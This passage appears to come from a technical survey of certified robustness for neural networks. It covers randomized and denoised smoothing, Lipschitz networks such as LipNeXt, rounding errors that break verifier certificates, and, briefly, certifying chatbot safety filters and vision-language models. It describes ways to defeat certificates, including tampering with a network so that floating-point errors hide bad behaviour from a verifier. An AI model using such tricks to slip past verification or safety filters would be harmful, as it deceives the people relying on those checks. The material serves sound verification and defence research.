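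Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65 per cent of test images at σ = 0.25. The prediction procedure abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate, which happened on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000.

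The certificate applies to g, the vote over infinitely many copies, which the quicker procedure only approximates. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can't change the true majority but may be able to push it close to a tie, making the procedure abstain. The certificate alone doesn't prevent this attack, which matters where abstaining is harmful, such as in a vehicle that must act on what its camera records.

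### From 49 to 71 per cent

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on noisy photographs and ran the certification on 500 test images. The best noise level depends on the radius. The smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images with σ = 0.25 and 44 per cent with σ = 1, but only the stronger noise could certify radii of 2 or 3.

*Denoised smoothing* puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to be trained on noise. Together they form the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced the method in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) and used it to certify commercial image-recognition services whose internal workings they couldn't see. In that setting, their custom-trained denoisers gave lower certified accuracy than training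 on noise did.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to predict clean pictures from noisy ones, and they generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Carlini and colleagues used a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, both without further training. They scaled each noisy image to match a noise level the diffusion model was trained on, denoised it in a single step and classified the result.

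A single denoising step worked better than the usual many steps. The full process produces sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that weren't in the original, which can turn the object into something else. A single step produces a blurry image that usually still shows the right object.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at five ℓ2 radii. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues developed DRT, which trains groups of networks together for smoothing. In every row except the last, the researchers could pick the best noise level for each radius.

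| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 16.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

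The diffusion model helps most at small radii. At a radius of 0.5 it raised the best certified accuracy from 57 to 71 per cent, but from 1.5 upwards DRT did better. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very strong noise even a single denoising step tends to add features of the wrong class.

Some of the gain comes from data, because their classifier had learned from many more pictures than earlier ones. They tested the effect of the extra data only on CIFAR-10, where a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a certified accuracy of 55.7 per cent at a radius of 0.5, compared with 63.0 per cent for one first trained on a larger collection. After additional training on denoised pictures, the classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8 per cent, ahead of every earlier method in their comparison. So the method doesn't depend on the extra data, at least on CIFAR-10.

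More recent work tries to get good results at both small and large radii from one classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker who changes the image might then also change the noise level, which the standard theorem assumes is fixed. They proved that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified ball. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level and certifies that its choice won't change within some radius, then a second classifies the image with that noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up. They also checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

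Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent on ImageNet over the previous method that adapts the noise, at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In percentage points, the gains are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8. When they ran plain denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5, it did better than their own method at all three radii, certifying 64.4, 52.4 and 34.8 per cent. It certified nothing at a radius of 2, where their method certified 17 per cent. The newer method therefore hasn't overtaken the 2022 results at radii of 0.5 and 1.0.

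### Two shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

One way to reduce the computation needed for sampling is to discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, showed that the usual formula can then be false. If nine out of ten copies are discarded and A gets 90 per cent of the remaining votes, only 9 per cent of all copies were both kept and labelled A. The theorem limits how much that 9 per cent can change as the image moves, but not the 90 per cent, because the number of copies kept also changes.

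The smallest counterexample from Khilji and colleagues takes a single number as input, with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6 per cent of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That is too large, because the vote flips at zero, only 0.1 away. Counting each label's votes as a share of *all* copies gives 18.4 and 13.6 per cent, and with these shares the formula gives exactly 0.1. The correction needs no extra runs of the network. Khilji and colleagues also found real label changes inside the claimed radii of a published confidence filter.

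A second shortcut replaces most of the sampling with an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once and treats everything before its last layer as linear near the image to calculate roughly how the outputs would vary under noise. It then samples from that distribution without running the network again, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The confidence bound accounts for chance in those samples but doesn't by itself account for the error in the linear approximation, which may be large under the strong noise that smoothing uses. The paper offers a theoretical justification for the certificates, but they depend on an assumption about the network that the original theorem doesn't need.

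### Why smoothing weakens in ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball of radius R. To cover an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the ball must contain the whole box in which every value can move by up to ε. The corners of that box are ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of values, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is R/√d. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same formula for Gaussian noise.

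For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 from the earlier example guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level. Covering the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires a σ of at least 1.6, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 already reduced the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier on unaltered images from 82.8 to 60 per cent.

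Cohen and colleagues argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate stronger noise and so get a larger certified radius. Shrinking a photograph from 224 × 224 to 56 × 56 pixels, for example, averages every 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise to a quarter. If σ could grow in proportion to √d, the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same at higher resolutions. In practice, researchers use the same noise levels of 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

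Other kinds of noise don't easily solve this problem. Hong and colleagues list an exponential noise whose ℓ∞ radius, λ · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), has no d in it. But the largest change this noise makes to any one pixel is typically around λd, so λ has to be tiny for ImageNet. With per-pixel noise comparable to σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is more than a hundred times smaller than with Gaussian noise.

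### A sensitivity limit built into the network

The alternative to a vote is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change. If the margin m changes by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance, then

m(x + r) ≥ m(x) − L‖r‖

and the prediction can't change while ‖r‖ is below m(x)/L. If L describes the whole list of scores, the radius is m(x)/(√2 · L), as in the discussion of the 2013 experiment. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, point out that this certificate costs a single run of the network, because the run that gives the prediction also gives the margin.

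The network used earlier to explain branch and bound has the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the origin, the margin m is 2.5. Where both ReLUs are on, m equals 2.5 − 2x₁, which changes by 2 per unit of distance. Where only one is on, the rate is √2. So L is 2 and the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact because the margin is zero at (1.25, 0).

Multiplying the layers' bounds, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet, also gives the right answer here. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every vector by exactly √2. The second adds the two ReLU outputs, which stretches a vector by at most √2, so the product is 2.

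Branch and bound proved that the same network's margin stays positive when both inputs range from −1 to 1. Even this exact certificate can't prove that, because the square's corners are 1.41 from the origin, outside the certified circle.

### Why orthogonal layers help

For most networks the product of layer bounds is far too large, because it allows for the worst case, in which the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together change nothing, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4.

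An *orthogonal* matrix has no direction that it stretches more than another. Its defining property is WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof that it preserves all lengths:

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth, which equals the product of the layers' individual bounds. Any remaining gap between the bound and the network's true Lipschitz constant comes from the nonlinear steps between those layers.

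A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it turns every negative number into zero, so different inputs can become identical. Over dozens of layers, this could make the scores change much more slowly than the bound allows, leaving small margins and small certificates. Designers of these networks often use functions that lose less information, such as MinMax, which sorts pairs of numbers, or the absolute value, which makes negative numbers positive instead of erasing them.

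A small Lipschitz constant alone doesn't make a network robust. Dividing all the scores of a fragile network by a million would divide both its Lipschitz constant L and its margins m by a million, leaving the radius m/L unchanged. Training has to produce large margins while the constant stays fixed.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind did badly on ImageNet. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Keeping their matrices orthogonal during training was also slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) redesigned the training and the layers, and trained networks with one and two billion parameters.

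An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a matrix, and the result is usually not orthogonal. Earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one at each use. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Because the steps are small, they can replace exp(A) with the first few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2, which takes only a few multiplications. Dropping the later terms introduces tiny errors, so they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

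LipNeXt also removes the convolutions, which image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the shifted channels with the rest.

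This crude operation is enough to let the network use the layout of a picture. On CIFAR-10, a version without shifts classified 62.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0 per cent for the standard version. Shifting every channel gave 79.0 per cent, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

The ImageNet results below include two earlier designs of the same kind, LiResNet and BRONet. Some versions of these models also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. The smaller radius, 36/255, is about 0.14. All results are percentages.

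| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.14 | Ordinary, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
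| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 8 points higher than LiResNet's and classifies more than twice as many unaltered images correctly. This is real progress, although LiResNet has about a fortieth of the parameters and is the only earlier network with a result at that radius. At 0.14, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the version of BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, but may improve with them, as it did on CIFAR-10.

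Scaling up the network still raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Doubling the parameters from one billion to two billion added 1.3 percentage points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 at a radius of 0.14. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2 to 26.8 per cent, slightly below the result with 64 layers.

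### Which certificate is worth more?

Both methods certify ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which allows a direct comparison.

| | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 37% | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57% | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Guarantee | probabilistic | probabilistic | deterministic |
| Certified object | vote over noisy copies | vote over noisy copies | the network itself |
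| Noisy copies needed to estimate the vote | 100,000 | 10,000 | none |

Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, while Hu and colleagues certify 41.2 per cent at a radius less than a third as large. Part of the difference comes from the extra data used to build the smoothed classifier, but even the 2019 version of smoothing certifies more images at a radius of 1 than LipNeXt does.

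Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers are closer on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt, with half a billion parameters and generated training images, certifies 68.6 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42. The best smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 79.3 per cent at 0.25 and 65.5 per cent at 0.5. LipNeXt classifies 92.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and the smoothed classifier 91.2 per cent, so on this dataset the Lipschitz network's guarantees no longer come with lower ordinary accuracy. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, and a Lipschitz network has to separate them all without letting its scores change quickly.

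The Lipschitz network needs far less computation to certify an image than randomised smoothing does. Its certificate comes with the prediction, so a system could check the radius of every image it receives. Carlini and colleagues report a running time of 1.5 seconds with 32 images in a batch. Even if that is the time for the whole batch, classifying 10,000 noisy copies of one photograph takes almost eight minutes on a graphics processor. They therefore certified only 1,000 test images, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 37 per cent could easily be off by four points in either direction.

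A smoothing certificate covers only the base classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of the input. If an engineer skips the noisy copies to save time and runs the base classifier directly, the certificate no longer applies, even though the weights are the same. A Lipschitz certificate holds for the network as it normally runs, apart from rounding errors.

Hu and colleagues argue that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1 per cent makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. This seems the weaker of their two objections. Lowering the rate to one in a million would reduce the largest radii by only about 5 per cent, and few other parts of such a system are likely to be that reliable. Their other objection, that smoothing needs too many runs per image, is harder to answer. The number of runs makes smoothing impractical for certifying each frame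 from a camera, for example, though it is acceptable for checking a few important images offline.

Neither certificate shows that the answer is right, because local robustness doesn't depend on the true label. Researchers can exclude stable but wrong answers only when they know the labels, as they do on a test set but not in deployment. LipNeXt at a radius of 1 misclassifies 59 per cent even of unaltered photographs.

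## Proved networks that behave differently when run

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The program that classifies the pictures uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The two versions usually give nearly identical scores. But a certificate guarantees only that the margin stays above zero, and a rounding error can push a small enough margin below zero.

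### Why the order of addition matters

The 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Just above that, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. So 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, and the order of the terms changes the result:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The example comes from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). Precision can also change the result. Added from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format, the usual default for neural networks, and 1 in 64-bit.

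The weighted sum in each unit of a network often has hundreds or thousands of terms. A single processor core may add them from left to right. A graphics processor splits the sum among many small processing units and then combines their partial results. The split can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed at once. Libraries also compute convolutions in several ways, some of which trade accuracy for speed. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural network computations, adds that scheduling can also vary, so two runs of the same program can give different results.

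These details aren't available to verifiers, which read the network from an ONNX file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that this format doesn't specify the implementation precisely enough.

### Counterexamples to proved networks

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can break real certificates. They used MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, on two image classifiers trained on adversarial examples. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified and ran the network with five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases.

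"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes an attack that uses rounding errors to fool networks checked by the verifier MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they found the point in the perturbation set where the margin was smallest and made random changes of about 0.0000002 to its pixels. Changes that small barely affect the exact scores, but they change the rounding errors. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had proved safe. Winograd, the fastest but least accurate convolution method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

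Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger ε than the one claimed as a fix, because it still provides no guarantee. For instance, a network could have a margin of 10⁻⁹ throughout the larger set of inputs, and a rounding error of 10⁻⁶ could then change its answer anywhere in the smaller set.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify an image with only a thin margin. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they could make CROWN issue a false certificate too.

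Rounding can also cause errors inside the verifier. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that caused numerical errors in the solver behind MIPVerify, so that it certified inputs that were not robust. Szász and colleagues later obtained results for eight verifier configurations on this attack. Three failed, which they attribute to the optimisation software those three rely on. Verifiers that only propagate bounds can avoid such errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

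### Theoretical and practical soundness

With careful rounding of this kind, a verifier that computes in floating point still produces bounds that contain the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier *theoretically sound*. A *practically sound* verifier has bounds that contain every result the deployed network could return, whatever order of operations its machine uses.

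The earlier sum shows how a verifier can be sound in theory but not in practice. Suppose it uses interval arithmetic with careful rounding.

- If it computes 2⁵³ + 1 first, it has to widen the result to the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers.
- If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first, nothing needs rounding, and the interval is exactly 1. That is the correct sum, but a machine that adds in the other order returns 0.

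Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order. If the machine may add in any order, the verifier's interval can miss a possible result for some inputs and some choices of the verifier's order. Computing the bounds with the orders that produce the lowest and highest results would prevent this, but nobody knows a fast way to find those orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest or by absolute value doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders is NP-hard. The linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness, because they reduce to intervals for a sum of constants.

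The experiments used an MNIST classifier modified to work normally under some numerical conditions and give wrong answers under others. Its accuracy could be 98.11 per cent in one setting and 0.11 per cent in another. For one version, changing the batch size from ten images to one was enough to switch its behaviour, even on the same graphics processor and library.

They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them. All ten configurations passed the easiest of the three tests that depended on the order of addition, and four passed the second, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck. All ten failed the hardest one and a test that depended on the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so none was practically sound.

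The precision failure is the more worrying of the two in practice, because an ordinary change of number format triggered the wrong answers. It is also easier to prevent, by verifying the network at the precision it will use. The network in the hardest order test behaved normally in all eight settings that Szász and colleagues tried. They found no machine on which it misbehaves, but one could exist, and a sound verifier has to allow for that.

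### Accident or deception?

These experiments used networks or images designed to cause rounding errors that matter. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters in ordinary cases by testing a certifier that should have been about as trustworthy as any.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs written in it. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input changes. It multiplies the layers' bounds in the usual way, except that for the last layer it uses only the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. The proof establishes that the resulting limit is valid,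 taking the standard Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as an axiom. The certifier works with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but its guarantee assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at ℓ2 radii of roughly 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a gradient attack found none with ordinary 8-bit images.

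Murray then altered the networks' parameters in a way that hardly affected their exact scores but made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier's calculations stayed the same, and it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. This time the attack did find false certificates at the normal radii:

| Dataset | Before tampering | After tampering | Share of certificates refuted |
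|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The attack may have missed some, so the true numbers could be higher.

For a network trained in good faith, rounding seems a minor problem. Most certified images pass by a wide margin, and the certificates of the few that don't would be wrong only if a rounding error happened to change the result. An attacker who controls the input can search for such cases, as Jia and Rinard did, but gains little from them because most classifiers have plenty of uncertified images that are much easier to attack.

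A proved network that behaves differently when run is a serious problem if its supplier wants to deceive the buyer. The supplier can use rounding errors to hide bad behaviour from a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. Testing the network on the machine that will run it would expose a drop in accuracy to 0.11 per cent, but probably wouldn't expose Murray's altered MNIST network, whose accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. A buyer who can't trust the supplier needs a certificate that covers the network as it runs.

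### Certificates that allow for rounding

One way to get such a certificate is to fix the order of operations. If the deployed program always rounds the same way and adds in the same order, a verifier can follow it step by step, and Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound. ONNX files leave out the necessary details, so a few researchers verify the network's C code instead. *TAO* notes that libraries with reproducible results exist but take extra computing time and engineering work. The certificate would also stop applying if a library update or a different chip changed the order.

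Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by using whole-number multiples of some small step. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided no sum gets too large for the format. Jia and Rinard describe a version that works on floating-point hardware. Suppose all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every exact sum of products. If the machine's error is always below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes it, so the verifier and the machine compute the same function. But the network has to work with such coarse numbers. When Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied robust training much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

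A third option is to leave the network alone and demand a larger margin. Whatever the order, the rounding error in a floating-point sum of n numbers is at most roughly

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻⁵³ for the 64-bit format. For the three numbers in the earlier example this comes to about 4, which easily covers the actual error of 1. The bound is large when big numbers cancel each other out. This makes it useful against tampering, because a network with unusually large rounding errors will have trouble getting a certificate.

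Murray applies standard error bounds to Lipschitz certificates. Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds a separate term. In outline, the condition becomes

margin > L · ε + allowance for rounding

The allowance has to cover every input in the perturbation set, and a further check rules out numbers too large for the format.

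The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attack had refuted, and it needs only milliseconds per image. The stricter condition eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment could recover most of them. Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, apparently the only other public tool that allows for rounding in networks of this size. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's allowance for rounding was so large that it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

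So far the method works only for fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, and the networks tested were far smaller than LipNeXt. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not formally verified.

### Testing the verifiers

A Lipschitz certifier is small enough that all of its code can be proved correct. General-purpose verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are much larger, and their developers mostly rely on testing. Testing a verifier is difficult because someone has to know the right answers.

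Troxell and colleagues built their difficult networks partly for this reason, and each comes with a mathematical proof that it is robust. Several verifiers nevertheless reported counterexamples, for instance when ε was 99.9 per cent of the exact robustness radius. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, which let a tool accept a point that only nearly violates the property. One popular verifier made a more dangerous error on a separate set of networks known *not* to be robust. It mishandled properties containing "or" and reported some of these networks as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

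The annual verification competition has two benchmarks for the same purpose. In sat_relu, which is built from logic puzzles, half of the puzzles have solutions. SoundnessBench contains 60 tasks, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only penalty in 2026 was on that benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues list the penalised answers for each tool in the regular track:

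| Tool | Penalised answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu (14) |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools had none. The list includes both false answers and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, reports a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, which probably explains most of its 955.

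Having few penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because a false proof is penalised only if another tool refutes it. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and searching, and its developer calls its "proved" answers unsound. It still got credit for 204 of them and only two penalties. For tasks with known answers, the organisers plan to explore scoring tools against those answers.

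### What counts as a counterexample?

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. This allowed for rounding, but it also meant that one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. For example, the prediction of the two-input network from the first section at (0.6, 0.2) first reaches a tie at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15. With a limit of 0.14999, the network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.00002. If the organisers allowed an error of 0.0001 in the scores, they would also have to accept the input with that margin as a counterexample.

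Since 2026, the input in a counterexample has to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software and check the scores. If the scores violate the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and can be used to penalise tools that claimed a proof. If they violate it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample is not penalised, but the result doesn't count against other tools' proofs.

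Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also uses floating-point numbers, so a borderline counterexample may be valid with one software version and invalid with another. Specifying the version makes the decision repeatable, but it can't determine what the network does in exact arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every "proved" answer, though they give no date. For the two-ReLU network used to explain branch and bound, such a proof would list the three cases and a lower bound on the margin for each. A separate program would check that the cases cover the whole square and that each bound follows from the network's weights. It could be far simpler than the verifier because it wouldn't have to search for the cases or choose good bounds. Omri Isac and colleagues published a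 method for producing proofs of neural network properties in 2022, and the NeuralSAT team has since worked on generating and checking such proofs.

Proofs of this kind would protect users from bugs in the verifier, but they could be very long for hard problems. They would also rest on the verifier's assumptions about arithmetic. A correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic would still miss behaviour caused by rounding, unless its bounds allowed for rounding.

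## Certificates for language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a list of 50,257. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and then computes with real numbers as an image classifier does. But most points near the embedding of "wine" don't correspond to any word, whereas slightly brightening a picture still produces a picture.

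Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also change a model's prediction. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's "thoughtful" response to delayed flights. A model that classifies this as praise may change its prediction if "polite" replaces "thoughtful".

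The output is even harder to handle, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, many of which mean the same thing. Requiring exactly the same answer for every similar prompt would be pointless, so researchers certify narrower properties. They may certify that a classifier's label stays the same when an attacker can replace a few words, or that a safety filter's verdict stays the same when an attacker can add tokens to a harmful request. They may also certify a limit on how often an attack succeeds.

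A second model can sort free-text answers into a few classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for models that take a picture and a question. The method adds noise to the picture, labels each answer harmful or harmless, and applies the smoothing theorem to the vote. The text stays fixed, so the certificate covers only changes to the picture.

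The guarantee depends on how the sorting model errs. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate ε, and a share q of answers is measured as harmless, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For q above one half this is never less than q, so ignoring the errors is safe. But a real sorting model may err mostly in one direction. If it labels a fifth of harmful answers as harmless and never flags a harmless one, a measured share of 90 per cent corresponds to a true share of 87.5 per cent, and the certified radius is too large.

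### Boxes around paraphrases

The safeNLP benchmark in the annual verification competition stays closest to the methods used for images. It has two filters for chatbots. One should recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires a chatbot to answer honestly. The other should recognise medical questions, so that the chatbot doesn't give dangerous advice. Each task takes five steps:

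1. Take a sentence the filter should catch, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Make variants of it with typos and with missing, repeated or reordered words, and have a chatbot rephrase it.
3. Convert every variant into 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model trained to put sentences of similar meaning close together.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that a small network with 128 ReLUs gives the right class everywhere in the box.

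Current verifiers do this easily. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

The answers are harder to interpret. A proof covers every point in the box, but it applies only to the small network and not to Sentence-BERT. The guarantee extends to a new paraphrase only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, which nobody can tell by reading the paraphrase. Counterexamples are also hard to relate to real text, because each is a list of 30 numbers that the network misclassifies, and there may be no sentence with that embedding.

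Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, who developed the method behind safeNLP, measured the problem in *NLP Verification* (2024) by generating new variants of the sentences and counting how many fell inside the boxes. They compared boxes drawn around variants with cubes centred on each sentence.

| Filter and boxes | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, trained on such boxes | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
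| Robot questions, cubes of ±0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cubes of ±0.05 | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, boxes around variants | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions, cubes of ±0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
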